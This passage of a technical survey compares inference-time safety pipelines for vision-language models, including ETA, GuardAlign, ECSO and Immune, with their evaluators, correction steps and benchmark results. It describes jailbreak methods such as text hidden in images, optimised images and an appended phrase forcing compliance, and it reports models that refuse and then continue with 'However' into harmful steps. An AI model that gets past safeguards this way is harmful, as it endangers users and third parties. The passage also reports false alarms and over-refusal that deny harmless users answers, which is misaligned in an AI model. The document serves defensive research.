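ETA corrects an answer only if it flags both the image and the answer. Suppose two evaluators each catch 90% of harmful cases and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. Requiring both flags would catch $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of harmful cases and wrongly flag $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25\%$ of harmless ones. Requiring at least one flag would catch $1 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = 99\%$ of harmful cases, but would also wrongly flag $1 - 0.95 \times 0.95 = 9.75\%$ of harmless ones.

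Harmless requests usually far outnumber harmful ones, which makes the false alarms more important than the percentages suggest. With 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, the results would be:

| Rule | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator alone | 90 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Both must flag | 81 of 100 | about 25 of 9,900 |
| Either may flag | 99 of 100 | about 965 of 9,900 |

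Requiring both flags misses 18 more harmful cases than requiring only one, but about 940 fewer harmless users get an unnecessary correction. Which rule is better depends on how bad a missed harm would be and how much correction damages a harmless answer.

Ding and colleagues compared the same rules on LLaVA-1.5-7B, measuring safety on SPA-VL Harm and accuracy on TextVQA:

| Rule | Unsafe rate | TextVQA accuracy | Harmless cases wrongly flagged |
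|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 46.04% | 58.20 | – |
| Image score only | 12.45% | 55.52 | 4.44% |
| Answer score only | 13.21% | 57.57 | 1.76% |
| Either may flag | 11.70% | 55.11 | 5.98% |
| Both must flag (ETA) | 16.98% | 58.15 | 0.34% |

They chose the last rule because it almost completely preserves accuracy. The answer score alone is also a strong alternative. On 265 questions, it leaves 35 unsafe answers instead of 45, but it lowers TextVQA accuracy by 0.58 points. That might well be a good trade for a service that children use, for example. The image score alone is harder to justify, since it loses about two more points of accuracy than the answer score and prevents only two more unsafe answers.

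These unsafe rates depend on both how many harmful drafts each rule caught and how well the correction step worked. Some of the 31 unsafe answers left under the "either" rule may have been flagged and then corrected badly.

ETA's two evaluators wrongly flag the same harmless cases more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. Both flag 0.34% of harmless cases, more than four times the 0.08% expected from independent mistakes (4.44% of 1.76%). This is to be expected, because a harmless question about a violent photograph is likely to produce an answer that mentions violence. Requiring both flags still removes most false alarms.

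The main case ETA's rule misses is an openly harmful question paired with a harmless picture, because the image passes the check. When Ding and colleagues tested ETA on text-only requests, they used the answer score alone, as there was no image to check. The same request with the same draft answer could therefore trigger a correction when sent by itself but not when sent with a holiday photo. VLSafe consists of harmful questions paired with harmless pictures, but they did not include it in their main safety tests of ETA.

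A developer can make the pipeline stricter by lowering the image threshold or raising the answer threshold. Ding and colleagues tried a range of values for both thresholds and found, as expected, that safer settings made the model less useful.

### Looking for harm in parts of a picture

CLIP reduces a whole image to one vector, and a small harmful detail can get lost in it. *GuardAlign* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that whole-image scores for safe and unsafe images overlapped on SPA-VL, whose web images often contain many objects. Any threshold therefore misses some unsafe images or flags some safe ones.

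A simplified example is a photograph of a market divided into three patches. Their similarities to the description "a weapon" are 0.10 for a fruit stall, 0.08 for some shoppers and 0.65 for a man holding a knife. The average is about 0.28. A harmless kitchen photograph might have the same average because every patch shows a few utensils and scores 0.28. Background dilutes CLIP's whole-image vector in much the same way, although the vector isn't literally an average of the image's patches.

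GuardAlign compares each patch with unsafe texts from eight categories, including violence, pornography and privacy, with ten wordings for each category. It uses optimal transport, a method for finding the way to turn one distribution into another with the least effort. The patches are like piles of sand, and the texts are like holes to fill. Each pile has a fixed size, each hole takes a fixed amount, and moving sand takes more effort when the patch and the text are less alike. The effort of moving one unit is 1 minus their cosine similarity.

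Here are invented costs for the market photograph, with three equal piles and two equal holes:

| Patch | Cost to "a weapon" | Cost to "a person under threat" | Average cost in the cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit stall | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.925 |
| Shoppers | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Man with knife | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

GuardAlign uses optimal transport to match image patches to descriptions of unsafe content. In an image with a knife, shoppers and a fruit stall, the optimal plan assigns all the knife patch's weight to "a weapon" and all the shoppers' weight to "a person under threat". It splits the fruit stall's weight equally between the two descriptions to fill their remaining capacity. The knife patch has an especially low transport score because it closely matches "a weapon". GuardAlign flags patches with low scores and blanks them out before the vision-language model receives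 the image.

Zhu and colleagues calculate the score of patch $m$ as

$$d_{\text{OT}}(m) = \sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{n=1}^{N} T_i(m,n)\,C_i(m,n)$$

Here $T_i(m,n)$ is the amount moved from the patch to wording $n$ of category $i$, $C_i(m,n)$ is the cost per unit, $C$ is the number of categories, and $N$ is the number of wordings in each. The pipeline flags the patch if the score is 0.42 or below.

As printed, this formula adds up the total cost of moving a patch's sand, so a small pile gets a low score even if the cost per grain is high. In the market example, each pile holds a third of the sand, which gives total costs of about 0.31, 0.27 and 0.12. All three, including the fruit, would fall below the threshold of 0.42. Adding more categories raises the scores and dividing the image into more patches lowers them, so the threshold only makes sense for a particular number of each, unless the software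 rescales the scores. Dividing each patch's score by the size of its pile would remove the problem.

The weighting of the patches is also unclear. Zhu and colleagues say that patches that confidently match a category get more weight, but their equation gives more weight to the uncertain ones. A missing minus sign would explain the discrepancy.

The unsafe texts are more puzzling, because most of those listed are questions about moderation, such as how lighting affects detection or where users can report illegal images, rather than descriptions of harmful content. CLIP learned to match pictures with text about them, so "a man threatening someone with a knife" should match a violent image patch better than a question about international guidelines would. A simple experiment could compare the two kinds of text.

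Still, the method seems to detect something useful. Zhu and colleagues compared the scores of safe and unsafe patches using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 12.49 with optimal transport and 1.12 with cosine similarity. On SPA-VL Harm, the unsafe rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B was 32.12% with only GuardAlign's other component, which strengthens a safety prefix, and 10.31% with patch detection added. They did not report patch detection alone in that comparison, so its separate effect is uncertain. Blanking out patches might also make some answers safer just because the model receives less of the image.

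The paper claims to prove that optimal transport never misclassifies more patches than cosine similarity, but the proof is invalid. It uses Chebyshev's inequality to derive an upper bound on each method's error rate, then treats the bound for cosine similarity as a lower bound. The method with the smaller upper bound can still have the higher error rate.

GuardAlign could miss unsafe answers even with a perfect patch detector, because it never checks the drafted answer. If the typed request is harmful but the picture isn't, GuardAlign depends entirely on the safety prefix.

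### Reading the request with a text-only model

LLM-Pipeline first sends the typed request to a text-only language model, Llama 3.1 in the final version. If that model refuses, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise, the vision-language model answers the request. Guo and colleagues reasoned that recent text models already have strong safety training that developers might as well use.

This works well when the harm is in the text of the request. On VLSafe, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 let through only 0.7% of harmful requests. Results vary by model, though. Qwen2.5-14B let through 22.3%, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama let through 6.2%, more than the smaller version.

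FigStep puts the harmful words in the image, which should leave a text-only model with little to detect. The four models Guo and colleagues tried let through between 26.2% and 36.8% of FigStep's requests. When they added a prompt that named the relevant type of harm, such as illegal activity, the share that the larger Llama let through fell from 35.2% to 2.8%. But in a real system, the type of harm isn't known in advance. A prompt listing every type would be more realistic, but might cause more refusals of harmless requests.

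Some apparent successes may not be detections. Guo and colleagues identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, and a text model that apologises for being unable to see an image could match one. The search also missed real refusals. Qwen2.5 seemed to let through far more harmful requests on VLGuard after it received captions, but the researchers read its replies and found that it was often refusing in words that weren't on their list.

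Captions can help a text model check images for harm. A vision-language model describes the picture, and the text model reads the description with the request. On MM-SafetyBench images that combined a picture with written words, captions cut the share that the smaller Llama let through from 80.1% to 47.0%, but the larger Llama's share fell only from 85.5% to 79.6%. Captions can leave out important details, and a request and a picture that are harmless separately can be harmful together.

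Guo and colleagues tested the full pipeline with LLaVA-1.5 on the harmless and harmful instructions for VLGuard's safe images. It balanced safety and helpfulness better than post-hoc fine-tuning, but the images in this comparison were all safe, which suits an evaluator that reads only text. They also argued that two of the harmful instructions Llama had classified as safe posed very little risk, so some of its misses may be labelling errors. They use LLM-Pipeline mainly to show how much existing text models can do, and don't present it as a superior defence.

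All five of Gou and colleagues' models were less accurate at judging a request than at judging the answer to it, even with a caption. This suggests a more general limit on checking requests.

### Guard models as evaluators

Guard models such as Llama Guard and MD-Judge, which grade answers in tests, can also evaluate answers inside a pipeline. A guard model is trained directly to judge safety, whereas ETA's reward model was trained to predict which answers people prefer and needed a special prompt to focus on safety. A text-only guard model can detect a harmful answer to a request hidden in an image if the answer makes the harm explicit. Like the reward model, it can't determine what a short answer refers to if that information is only in the image.

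Guard models that accept images could judge the picture, the question and the answer together. Meta released two such models, Llama Guard 3 Vision in 2024 and Llama Guard 4 in 2025. In principle, a model like this could allow the student's question about a war photograph and still flag a harmful question paired with a holiday photo, without any rule for combining separate flags. It would need more memory and computation than CLIP, and it could also miss harmful content if its training covered few kinds of image.

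Neither Ding and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues compared their evaluators with a guard model of this kind, so their results don't show whether a CLIP score with a reward model, or a search through patches, works better. Both groups graded the final answers with MD-Judge. Using it as the evaluator in the same experiment would bias the result, because a pipeline that corrected whatever MD-Judge flagged would score well even where MD-Judge was wrong. A fair comparison would need a different grader, preferably people.

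## How does a pipeline correct an unsafe answer?

The simplest correction step discards the flagged draft and sends a fixed message, such as "I cannot answer this question." A fixed message can't contain anything harmful, so the only unsafe answers that reach users are those the evaluator missed. This step also takes almost no computation.

The drawback is that the same message replaces every flagged draft. A user who uploads a suspicious letter and asks whether it is a scam learns nothing if the evaluator flags the draft by mistake. Even when a request is harmful, a reply that explains the danger or suggests a legal alternative can be more useful than the stock message.

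Gou and colleagues measured the cost of false alarms by giving LLaVA-1.5 a fixed refusal in place of ECSO's usual correction. They used three general tests of visual ability and treated all the questions as harmless:

| Test | No protection | ECSO's correction | Fixed refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME (out of 2,800) | 1,863 | 1,865 | 1,847 |
| MM-Vet (out of 100) | 30.5 | 30.6 | 30.0 |
| MMBench (out of 100) | 64.6 | 64.2 | 63.8 |

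The losses are small because ECSO flagged very few of these questions. On MMBench it flagged 1.23% of them, and answering those again instead of refusing recovered a little under half of the lost points. On MM-Vet it flagged one question out of 218, which is worth at most 0.46 points, so part of the 0.6-point gap must come from variation in GPT-4's marking. A service that receives more questions about medicine, crime or war would probably have more false alarms, and a fixed refusal would leave more harmless questions unanswered.

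### Answering again from a caption

ECSO's correction relies on the finding that most models refuse openly harmful questions when there is no image. It has two steps:

1. The model receives the image and the request again, and describes the image with the request in mind.
2. The pipeline removes the image. The model then answers the original request using the description as a hint, with an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

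In symbols,

$$c = F_\theta\bigl(v, P_{\text{trans}}(x)\bigr), \qquad y = F_\theta\bigl(\text{null}, P_{\text{gen}}(c, x)\bigr)$$

where $c$ is the caption, $y$ the new answer, and $F_\theta$, $v$ and $x$ are the model, image and request as before. $P_{\text{trans}}$ and $P_{\text{gen}}$ are the wordings of the two prompts, and "null" means that the model gets no image.

In one example, a user uploads a drawing of a bomb and asks how to manufacture "this" in real life. The typed words are harmless by themselves, but the caption describes a black bomb with a yellow fuse. The language backbone now receives the word "bomb" as text and refuses.

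On the eight MM-SafetyBench scenarios that Gou and colleagues used, the method raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of harmless answers from 48.1% to 90.3% when the harmful words were shown as an image. The model's share on plain text questions was lower, at 81.9%, and they attribute the difference to the instruction to be harmless and ethical.

They also argue that removing the image is the key to safer answers. Their results on VLSafe, where the harm is in the typed question, only partly support this. Without protection, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmless answers about 20% of the time. Adding the caption and the safety instruction while keeping the image raised this to 85.6%, and removing the image raised it to 91.8%, so most of the improvement did not require removing the image. Removing it mattered more on MM-SafetyBench, where the harm is in the image.

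ECSO can't make the model safer than its backbone. On the five MM-SafetyBench scenarios about politics, government and professional advice, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave acceptable answers to only 10.5% of the text-only questions. When the questions came with pictures that combined a drawing and written words, the share was about 2%, with or without ECSO.

Gou and colleagues also tried sending the caption to the original language model, as it was before training on images. This raised the share of harmless answers on VLSafe from 81.6% to 89.0% for InternLM-XComposer-7B, but only from 91.8% to 93.3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The result fits the idea that training on images had made the models less likely to refuse some requests. However, running ECSO this way requires keeping two language models in memory.

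Developers can also use the corrected answers as training data. Gou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 232 answers that ECSO had corrected, mixed with some of the model's ordinary answers. The fine-tuned model gave harmless answers to 81.4% of the MM-SafetyBench questions, compared with 73.7% after similar training on 232 examples from VLGuard. With ECSO running, the original model reached 86.4% and the model trained on ECSO's corrections reached 90.1%.

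### What a caption leaves out

A caption leaves out much of what is in an image, so ECSO includes the user's request in the captioning prompt. In one example, the user asks about the positions of two elephants. The model answers correctly when the caption is written with the question in mind and gives their positions, but incorrectly when a general caption omits those positions.

The average effect on harmless questions was small. ShareGPT4V-7B scored 66.5 on MMBench without protection, 66.1 with ECSO, and 65.8 when the captioning prompt left out the question. But most answers in this test never went through the correction step, so the averages are weak evidence of how good the captions were.

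Missing details can also make an answer less safe. Suppose a user photographs two bottles under the sink and asks whether to mix them to clean the bath. If the caption mentions "two cleaning products" but not the labels, the backbone cannot determine that mixing them produces a toxic gas.

*When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), a benchmark of safety in daily life, replaced images with captions in 400 examples where the image contained information missing from the text. The captions did not improve the results of InternVL2.5-8B-MPO or Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and Llama-3.2-Vision-11B gained only about 4.75%. The paper attributes this to risks in small visual details that captions often miss. ECSO's tests were easier in this respect because the harm was usually in the typed question or in large printed words that a caption could copy.

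For some newer models, removing the image may take away useful evidence. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) tests models on conversations in which a user's intent becomes clear over several turns. Turning the visual context into text did not help LLaVA-7B recognise that intent, and stronger models showed more safety awareness when they had the image.

*Vision-Free Retrieval* (2025) gives a rough measure of how much image descriptions omit. It compared descriptions generated for an image search system with the object labels of the COCO photographs. The match was 69% when the exact name of each object class was required. The descriptions probably omit less than this suggests, since "man" would not match the label "person". However, object names don't cover positions, labels on bottles or many other details that affect safety.

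Captions can also add details that are not in the image. Gou and colleagues show a FigStep image with a harmful heading and three blank list items, which Qwen-VL-Chat filled with invented steps when it captioned the image. The model still refused the request, but an invented detail could mislead it about a harmless image.

The captioning step is also vulnerable because the model still has to process the image to describe it. When Gou and colleagues gave MiniGPT-4 an image optimised to produce harmful text, the model's caption was hate speech about humanity. The final answer was still a refusal, but ECSO does not check captions or final answers for harm.

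Later systems try to produce better descriptions. *DefenSee* (2025) has GPT-4o describe several versions of the image and uses a separate program to extract any text. Several descriptions are less likely than one to miss a detail, but they require more computation.

*SafeCap* (2026) trains the vision-language model to write captions that support safe decisions. A text-only model answers from each caption, and the caption earns a reward if that answer is as safe or unsafe as the vision-language model's own. This directly addresses missing safety details, but it is less convenient than methods that leave the model's weights unchanged.

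### Starting the answer with a safety prefix

ETA avoids captions and lets the model keep the image. It starts a new answer with "As an AI assistant," which makes a refusal more likely, and the model writes the rest. Ding and colleagues found that this prefix alone cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate on SPA-VL Harm from 46.04% to 30.94%, or from 122 to 82 unsafe answers on the test's 265 questions.

A common failure was an answer that began with a refusal and then gave the harmful information. In one example, the user asks how to exploit loopholes in the driving licence system. The model writes that it cannot condone illegal activities, then continues with "However," and lists several methods.

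The prefix sets only the opening words. The request and the image remain part of the input for every later token, so they can still lead the model to give a harmful answer after the first sentence. "However" is also a natural way to continue after a refusal, especially for a model trained to give detailed help.

The choice of prefix also seems to matter. Ding and colleagues show answers to two harmful requests with three different prefixes, each combined with ETA's search for safer sentences. For a request about defeating car alarms, the model simply refused after "I'm sorry", while after "As an AI assistant" it refused and then gave advice on protecting a car. After "I cannot", it refused but then described general tactics for thieves. Two requests are too few to identify the best prefix, but the last answer shows that a harmful continuation can survive the search.

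ETA's prefix also distorts attack success rates based on refusal phrases. The list that Ding and colleagues use includes "as an ai", which matches the opening words of every answer that ETA corrects. An answer can therefore count as a refusal even if it then gives harmful instructions. Ding and colleagues also report unsafe rates, which come from a judging model and don't have this problem.

### Choosing between candidate sentences

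To prevent harmful continuations, ETA builds the rest of the answer one sentence at a time:

1. The model writes five candidates for the next sentence, each following on from the sentences already accepted.
2. The pipeline gives each candidate a score.
3. It keeps the candidate with the highest score and discards the other four.
4. It repeats the process until the answer is complete.

ETA applies best-of-N sampling to each sentence, with *N* = 5. Best-of-N sampling usually means generating several complete answers and keeping the best one. Choosing sentence by sentence lets ETA reject a harmful "However" sentence before it influences the rest of the answer. Sentences also suit CLIP better than long answers, because CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens of text. Other methods make a similar choice at every token.

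The score combines safety with relevance to the picture:

$$S = a \times \text{CLIP score} + \text{reward}$$

The CLIP score measures how closely the new sentence matches the image. The same reward model that judged the draft computes the reward for the whole answer so far, including the new sentence. For the first sentence, $a = 0$, so only the reward counts. For every later sentence $i$, $a = 1/i$, so the CLIP score's influence gradually declines.

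As an illustration, take two candidates with invented scores. Candidate A closely describes the picture, while candidate B is more general but safer.

| Candidate | CLIP score | Reward | Total at sentence 2 | Total at sentence 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 | 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 |

A's advantage on the CLIP score is 0.10, which shrinks to 0.05 at sentence 2 and 0.033 at sentence 3. B's advantage on the reward stays at 0.04, so with these scores A wins at sentence 2 and B wins from sentence 3 onwards.

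It is worrying that A wins at sentence 2, because its reward of 0.05 is below 0.06, the threshold ETA's evaluator uses to classify a draft as unsafe. The scoring rule sets no minimum reward, so a close match to the picture can make up for a low one. If the picture is harmful, sentences that describe the harm may get higher CLIP scores.

A developer could add a veto by discarding every candidate with a reward of 0.06 or below. If none remained, the pipeline could sample more candidates or send a fixed refusal. The threshold might need adjusting, because Ding and colleagues chose it for complete drafts.

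ETA also sends the corrected answer to the user without a final check. Such a check would need almost no extra computation, because the reward for the last accepted sentence already covers the complete answer. The pipeline would only have to compare that reward with the threshold.

### How much can five candidates do?

Sampling can help only if at least one candidate is safe. If each candidate has a probability $p$ of being safe, and the candidates are independent, the probability that at least one of $N$ is safe is

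$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If 40% of candidates are safe, the chance that a set of five includes at least one safe candidate is $1 - 0.6^5 = 92\%$. If only 5% are safe, the chance drops to $1 - 0.95^5 = 23\%$, and the pipeline would need 45 candidates to reach 90%. Searching five candidates therefore helps a model that is sometimes safe much more than one that almost never is.

A longer answer gives the search more chances to fail. If each sentence independently had a 92% chance of having a safe candidate, a six-sentence answer would have one at every sentence only about 62% of the time. In practice the chances are linked, since a firm refusal in the first sentence makes a safe second sentence more likely and a harmful first sentence makes it less likely.

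These are the chances of having a safe candidate, but the pipeline still has to choose it. If the reward model scores a harmful sentence highest, adding candidates can make matters worse by giving the reward model more harmful sentences to overrate.

### Which part of ETA does the work?

The arithmetic suggests that the prefix and the search should work well together, because the prefix makes safe candidates more common. Ding and colleagues tested the parts separately on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The unsafe rates are for SPA-VL Harm, and GPT-4-Turbo gave the helpfulness scores:

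| Correction | Unsafe rate | Unsafe answers out of 265 | Helpfulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.04% | 122 | 7.64 |
| Prefix only | 30.94% | 82 | 8.25 |
| Search only | 32.08% | 85 | 8.10 |
| Prefix and search, without the CLIP score | 16.60% | 44 | 8.38 |
| Full method | 16.98% | 45 | 8.50 |

Alone, the prefix and the search each left roughly two-thirds of the original unsafe answers. If their effects multiplied, using both would leave about 57 unsafe answers, but the full method left 45. This fits the idea that the prefix improves the candidates available to the search.

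Adding the CLIP score raised helpfulness by 0.12 points and led to one more unsafe answer, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4-Turbo was also told to consider harmlessness, so part of the rise from 7.64 to 8.50 may reflect safer answers rather than more useful ones.

ETA corrects a draft only after two flags, so some of the 45 remaining failures never reached the correction step. When only one flag was required, 31 unsafe answers remained. If the drafts were the same in both runs, ETA never tried to correct at least 14 of the 45.

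Ding and colleagues' hybrid of ECSO's evaluator and ETA's correction allows a more direct comparison of the two corrections. They ran it with two models on the 40 instructions of the optimised-image test:

| Pipeline | LLaVA-1.5-7B, unsafe rate | InternVL-Chat-1.0-7B, unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| ECSO | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| ECSO's evaluator with ETA's correction | 25.0% | 32.5% |
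| Full ETA | 22.5% | 25.0% |

On this test, ETA's advantage over ECSO comes almost entirely from its correction. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, changing the correction cut the number of unsafe answers from 38 to 10, and then changing the evaluator cut it to 9. Changing the evaluator made slightly more difference on InternVL, where it cut the number from 13 to 10.

ECSO probably failed because the added phrase pushes the model to start by agreeing. ECSO removes the image but keeps the typed request, including this phrase. On AdvBench, which has no images, the phrase raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate from 10.77% to 98.85%. Removing the image can't help much if the text alone can stop the backbone from refusing.

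ETA puts its prefix at the start of the answer, where the model would otherwise agree to the request. On AdvBench with the added phrase, which tries to dictate how the answer opens, ETA cut the unsafe rate to 2.31%, while ECSO left it at 90.19%. The test used the prefix and the search together, so their separate effects remain unknown, but the prefix directly addresses the added phrase because the model can't choose its own opening.

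Phrase matching may also help explain ETA's failures on the optimised-image test. Seven of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 40 answers contained no phrase from the refusal list. Every corrected answer contains one because of the prefix, so these seven must have been drafts that ETA did not correct. They could account for up to seven of its nine unsafe answers.

The hybrid result may not apply to ordinary image-based attacks. On MM-SafetyBench, without the added phrase, ECSO and ETA left LLaVA-1.5-7B with almost identical unsafe rates of 15.89% and 15.83%. Running the hybrid on that test would show whether ETA's correction also does better when the harm is in the image. Pairing ETA's evaluators with ECSO's captions would show whether ECSO's correction improves when different answers are flagged.

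### Masking the image and strengthening the prefix

GuardAlign acts before the model writes anything. Blanking out the flagged patch in the earlier market photograph would remove the man with the knife but leave the fruit stall and the shoppers.

Blanking out part of an image can preserve more of the picture than a short caption, but it can still remove something the user needs. If a history student asks about the weapons in a war photograph, the model may base its answer on everything except the weapons. It might also guess what the blank area contained.

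GuardAlign adds a safety prefix to the prompt, instructing the model to answer in a harmless and ethical way and suggesting that it begin with "As an AI assistant". The model can ignore this suggestion, whereas ETA writes those words into the answer.

Zhu and colleagues found that LLaVA's attention to the prefix declined in deeper layers of the network. They blame this for answers that start with a refusal and then turn harmful. GuardAlign therefore increases attention to the prefix in the middle layers, where they say the model combines image and text most strongly:

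$$\hat{Z} = Z + \gamma\, M \circ Z$$

$Z$ contains the attention scores before the model converts them into weights that add up to 1. $M$ selects the scores between the words of the user's request and the words of the prefix, $\gamma$ sets the strength of the increase, and $\circ$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication.

Suppose a word in the request has an attention score of 1 for a prefix token and 2 for an image token. If these were the only two tokens, the prefix would get 27% of the attention. With $\gamma = 1.2$ and $M = 1$ for the prefix, its score would rise to 2.2 and its share to 55%. In GuardAlign, $M$ also grows with the match between the two tokens, so the increase can be larger.

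The formula doesn't fully fit the problem it is meant to solve. It changes how much the request's words attend to the prefix, but not how much the answer's words do, so it could only affect a late "However" sentence indirectly.

The position of the prefix is also unclear. Zhu and colleagues say it comes before the request, but its wording refers to "the above QUESTION". In a language model like LLaVA's backbone, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If the prefix came after the request, the request's words could not attend to it, and the change would have no effect.

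The results also give no direct evidence that strengthening the prefix helps. On SPA-VL Harm, LLaVA-1.5-7B had an unsafe rate of 32.12% with the strengthened prefix alone, slightly worse than the 30.94% with ETA's ordinary prefix. This comparison is indirect because ETA adds its prefix only after two flags, while GuardAlign seems to add one to every request. Zhu and colleagues did not report results for their prefix without the attention change.

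With masking added, changing $\gamma$ between 1.05 and 1.25 barely affected the unsafe rate, which stayed between 10.31% and 10.63%. Masking therefore looks like the more important part, although there was no test of masking alone. Masking is also easier to use with a commercial model, because the attention change requires access to the network's internal scores.

*Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) warns that safety prompts often lead to over-refusal, so adding one to every request is risky. ETA and ECSO limit this problem by leaving an answer unchanged unless they flag it as unsafe.

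GuardAlign generates only one answer, but it doesn't check what the model has written, so an answer that turns harmful halfway through still reaches the user. A developer could add ETA's reward model as a final check and send a fixed refusal whenever the score was too low. This would catch some of those answers, but it would require running a second model on every reply.

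## Can safety be steered during generation instead?

ECSO and ETA check a draft after the model finishes it, whereas steering methods intervene during generation. Some steering methods use a reward model to make safe tokens more likely. Others change the model's activations, the vectors that the network computes at each layer. Neither approach changes the model's weights.

### Choosing each token with a safety reward

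Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *IMMUNE*, apply a safety reward to every token of every answer. ETA's search, by contrast, compares whole sentences and runs only after two flags. Immune works as follows:

1. The vision-language model proposes ten likely next tokens.
2. For each token, Immune estimates the safety reward the finished answer would get if the model continued from there.
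3. It combines this estimate with the model's own probability for the token, then draws the next token from the result.

In symbols, the new probability of token $z$ is

$$\pi^*(z \mid s_t) = \frac{\pi(z \mid s_t)}{Z}\exp\left(\frac{Q(s_t, z)}{\alpha}\right)$$

where $s_t$ is the input and the answer so far, $\pi$ is the model's original probability, $Q$ is the expected safety reward, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller $\alpha$ gives the reward more influence.

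Suppose a model would start its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time, and the expected rewards are 1 and 4. With $\alpha = 1$, the value Ghosal and colleagues used, the weights are $0.9e^1 \approx 2.4$ and $0.1e^4 \approx 5.5$, so the probability of "Sorry" rises to 69%. With $\alpha = 2$, it would rise only to 33%.

Calculating $Q$ exactly would mean finishing the answer many times. Even one continuation for each of the ten tokens, at every step, would take hundreds of times as much computation as an ordinary answer. Yet Immune took only 4.98 seconds per answer on LLaVA-1.5, compared with 3.52 without it, so the software must estimate $Q$ with much less computation.

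Like ETA's search, Immune can choose only from what the model generates, which may explain why its results vary so much between models. Ghosal and colleagues tested it on JailBreakV-28K, which pairs jailbreak prompts written for text models with various images. The attack success rate fell from 56.4% to 2.1% on LLaVA-1.5, but only from 70.6% to 32.9% on the larger MiniGPT-4.

### Is training alone bound to fail?

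Ghosal and colleagues argue that safety training is insufficient because the developer has to move first. Training prepares a model for the prompts the developer has collected, and an attacker can then look for one that the collection doesn't cover. Immune moves second, because the attacker's prompt is already fixed when the model starts to write. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, moving second is never a disadvantage. (The paper prints the two orders of play the wrong way round, but its argument in words is clear.)

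However, Immune's decoding rule and reward model are also fixed in advance, so an attacker who knows them again moves second and can search for a prompt that defeats the whole system. Immune adapts its output to each prompt, but so does a trained model. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could target the reward model too.

They also prove a bound on how much safety reward an attack can cost:

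$$\Delta \le R_{\max}\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_{\text{adv}})} + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_* \,\|\, \rho)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the reward of an ideally safe model on ordinary prompts minus Immune's reward on attack prompts, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. The KL terms are Kullback–Leibler divergences, one between ordinary prompts $p_0$ and attack prompts $p_{\text{adv}}$, and the other between the ideal model $\rho_*$ and the original model $\rho$.

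The bound loosens as attack prompts become more unusual, so it guarantees little against something like an optimised image. It also covers only the reward, which may be high for a harmful answer that the reward model misjudges. And the proof assumes that Immune finds the best balance over whole answers, although the rule sets that balance one token at a time.

Ghosal and colleagues compared Immune with training, using Qwen-VL and a version of it trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO adjusts a model towards preferred answers without training a separate reward model, but the difference between the trained and original models implies a reward. They used this reward to run Immune with the same preferences.

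| Version of Qwen-VL | Attack success rate on JailBreakV-28K |
|---|---|
| Original | 22.99% |
| Trained with DPO | 18.07% |
| Immune with the DPO model's reward | 15.32% or 12.10%, depending on how it estimates $Q$ |
| Immune with a separate reward model | 8.58% |

The smallest gain over DPO may be 1.8 points rather than 2.75, because the DPO model's results across the twelve combinations of image and attack average 17.11%, not the reported 18.07%. The paper also prints the original model's figures in two places, and Immune's as well, without any change in the numbers, although it names Llama Guard 3 as the judge in one place and GPT-4 in the other.

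Steering with the separate reward model brought a much larger improvement, but the preferences changed as well, so the result doesn't show that steering works better than training. The DPO model learned from ratings of helpfulness, visual accuracy and ethics, while the separate reward model's training data included WildGuard, a safety dataset. A fairer test would train Qwen-VL on the same preferences as the separate reward model, or compare Immune with a model fine-tuned on VLGuard.

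Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) offer a stronger guarantee for text models in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. Their method, InferenceGuard, tracks an answer's safety cost during generation and penalises continuations that exceed a budget. They prove that answers stay within the budget with probability approaching one, provided that the penalty is large enough and the method solves the underlying decision problem exactly. The practical version only approximates that solution. The guarantee also depends on a given cost model, so it does not cover harm that the model misses. A cost model that couldn't process images would have the same problem as ETA's reward model when judging a one-word answer to a harmful question.

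### Directions in a model's activations

At each layer, LLaVA-1.5-7B represents a token as 4,096 numbers, called activations, which define a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A direction is an arrow in that space. Researchers often find one by averaging the activations for two groups of inputs, such as requests with and without an image, and subtracting one average from the other. If adding the direction to the model's activations makes it more likely to comply, subtracting the direction should make it more likely to refuse.

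In a simplified example, a model's activations have only two numbers, one for willingness to comply and one for what the picture shows. A harmful request without an image is at (1, 2), and adding the picture moves it to (4, 6). Subtracting the whole shift of (3, 4) returns the request to (1, 2), where the model refuses, but also removes the information about the picture. Subtracting only the change in willingness gives (1, 6), which keeps that information. Real activations have no labelled axes, so researchers have to estimate the direction for willingness from examples.

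CMRM subtracts the shift that an image causes in the model's activations. It estimates this shift by comparing a request's activations with and without a blank or corrupted image, either for each request or averaged over a dataset. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2025), Liu, Shang and colleagues report that this cut LLaVA-7B's unsafe rate from 61.53% to as low as 3.15%.

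ShiftDC, from Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), aims to preserve more of the image's information. It estimates a safety direction from the difference between harmful and harmless text requests, then removes only the part of the image's shift in the model's activations that lies along this direction.

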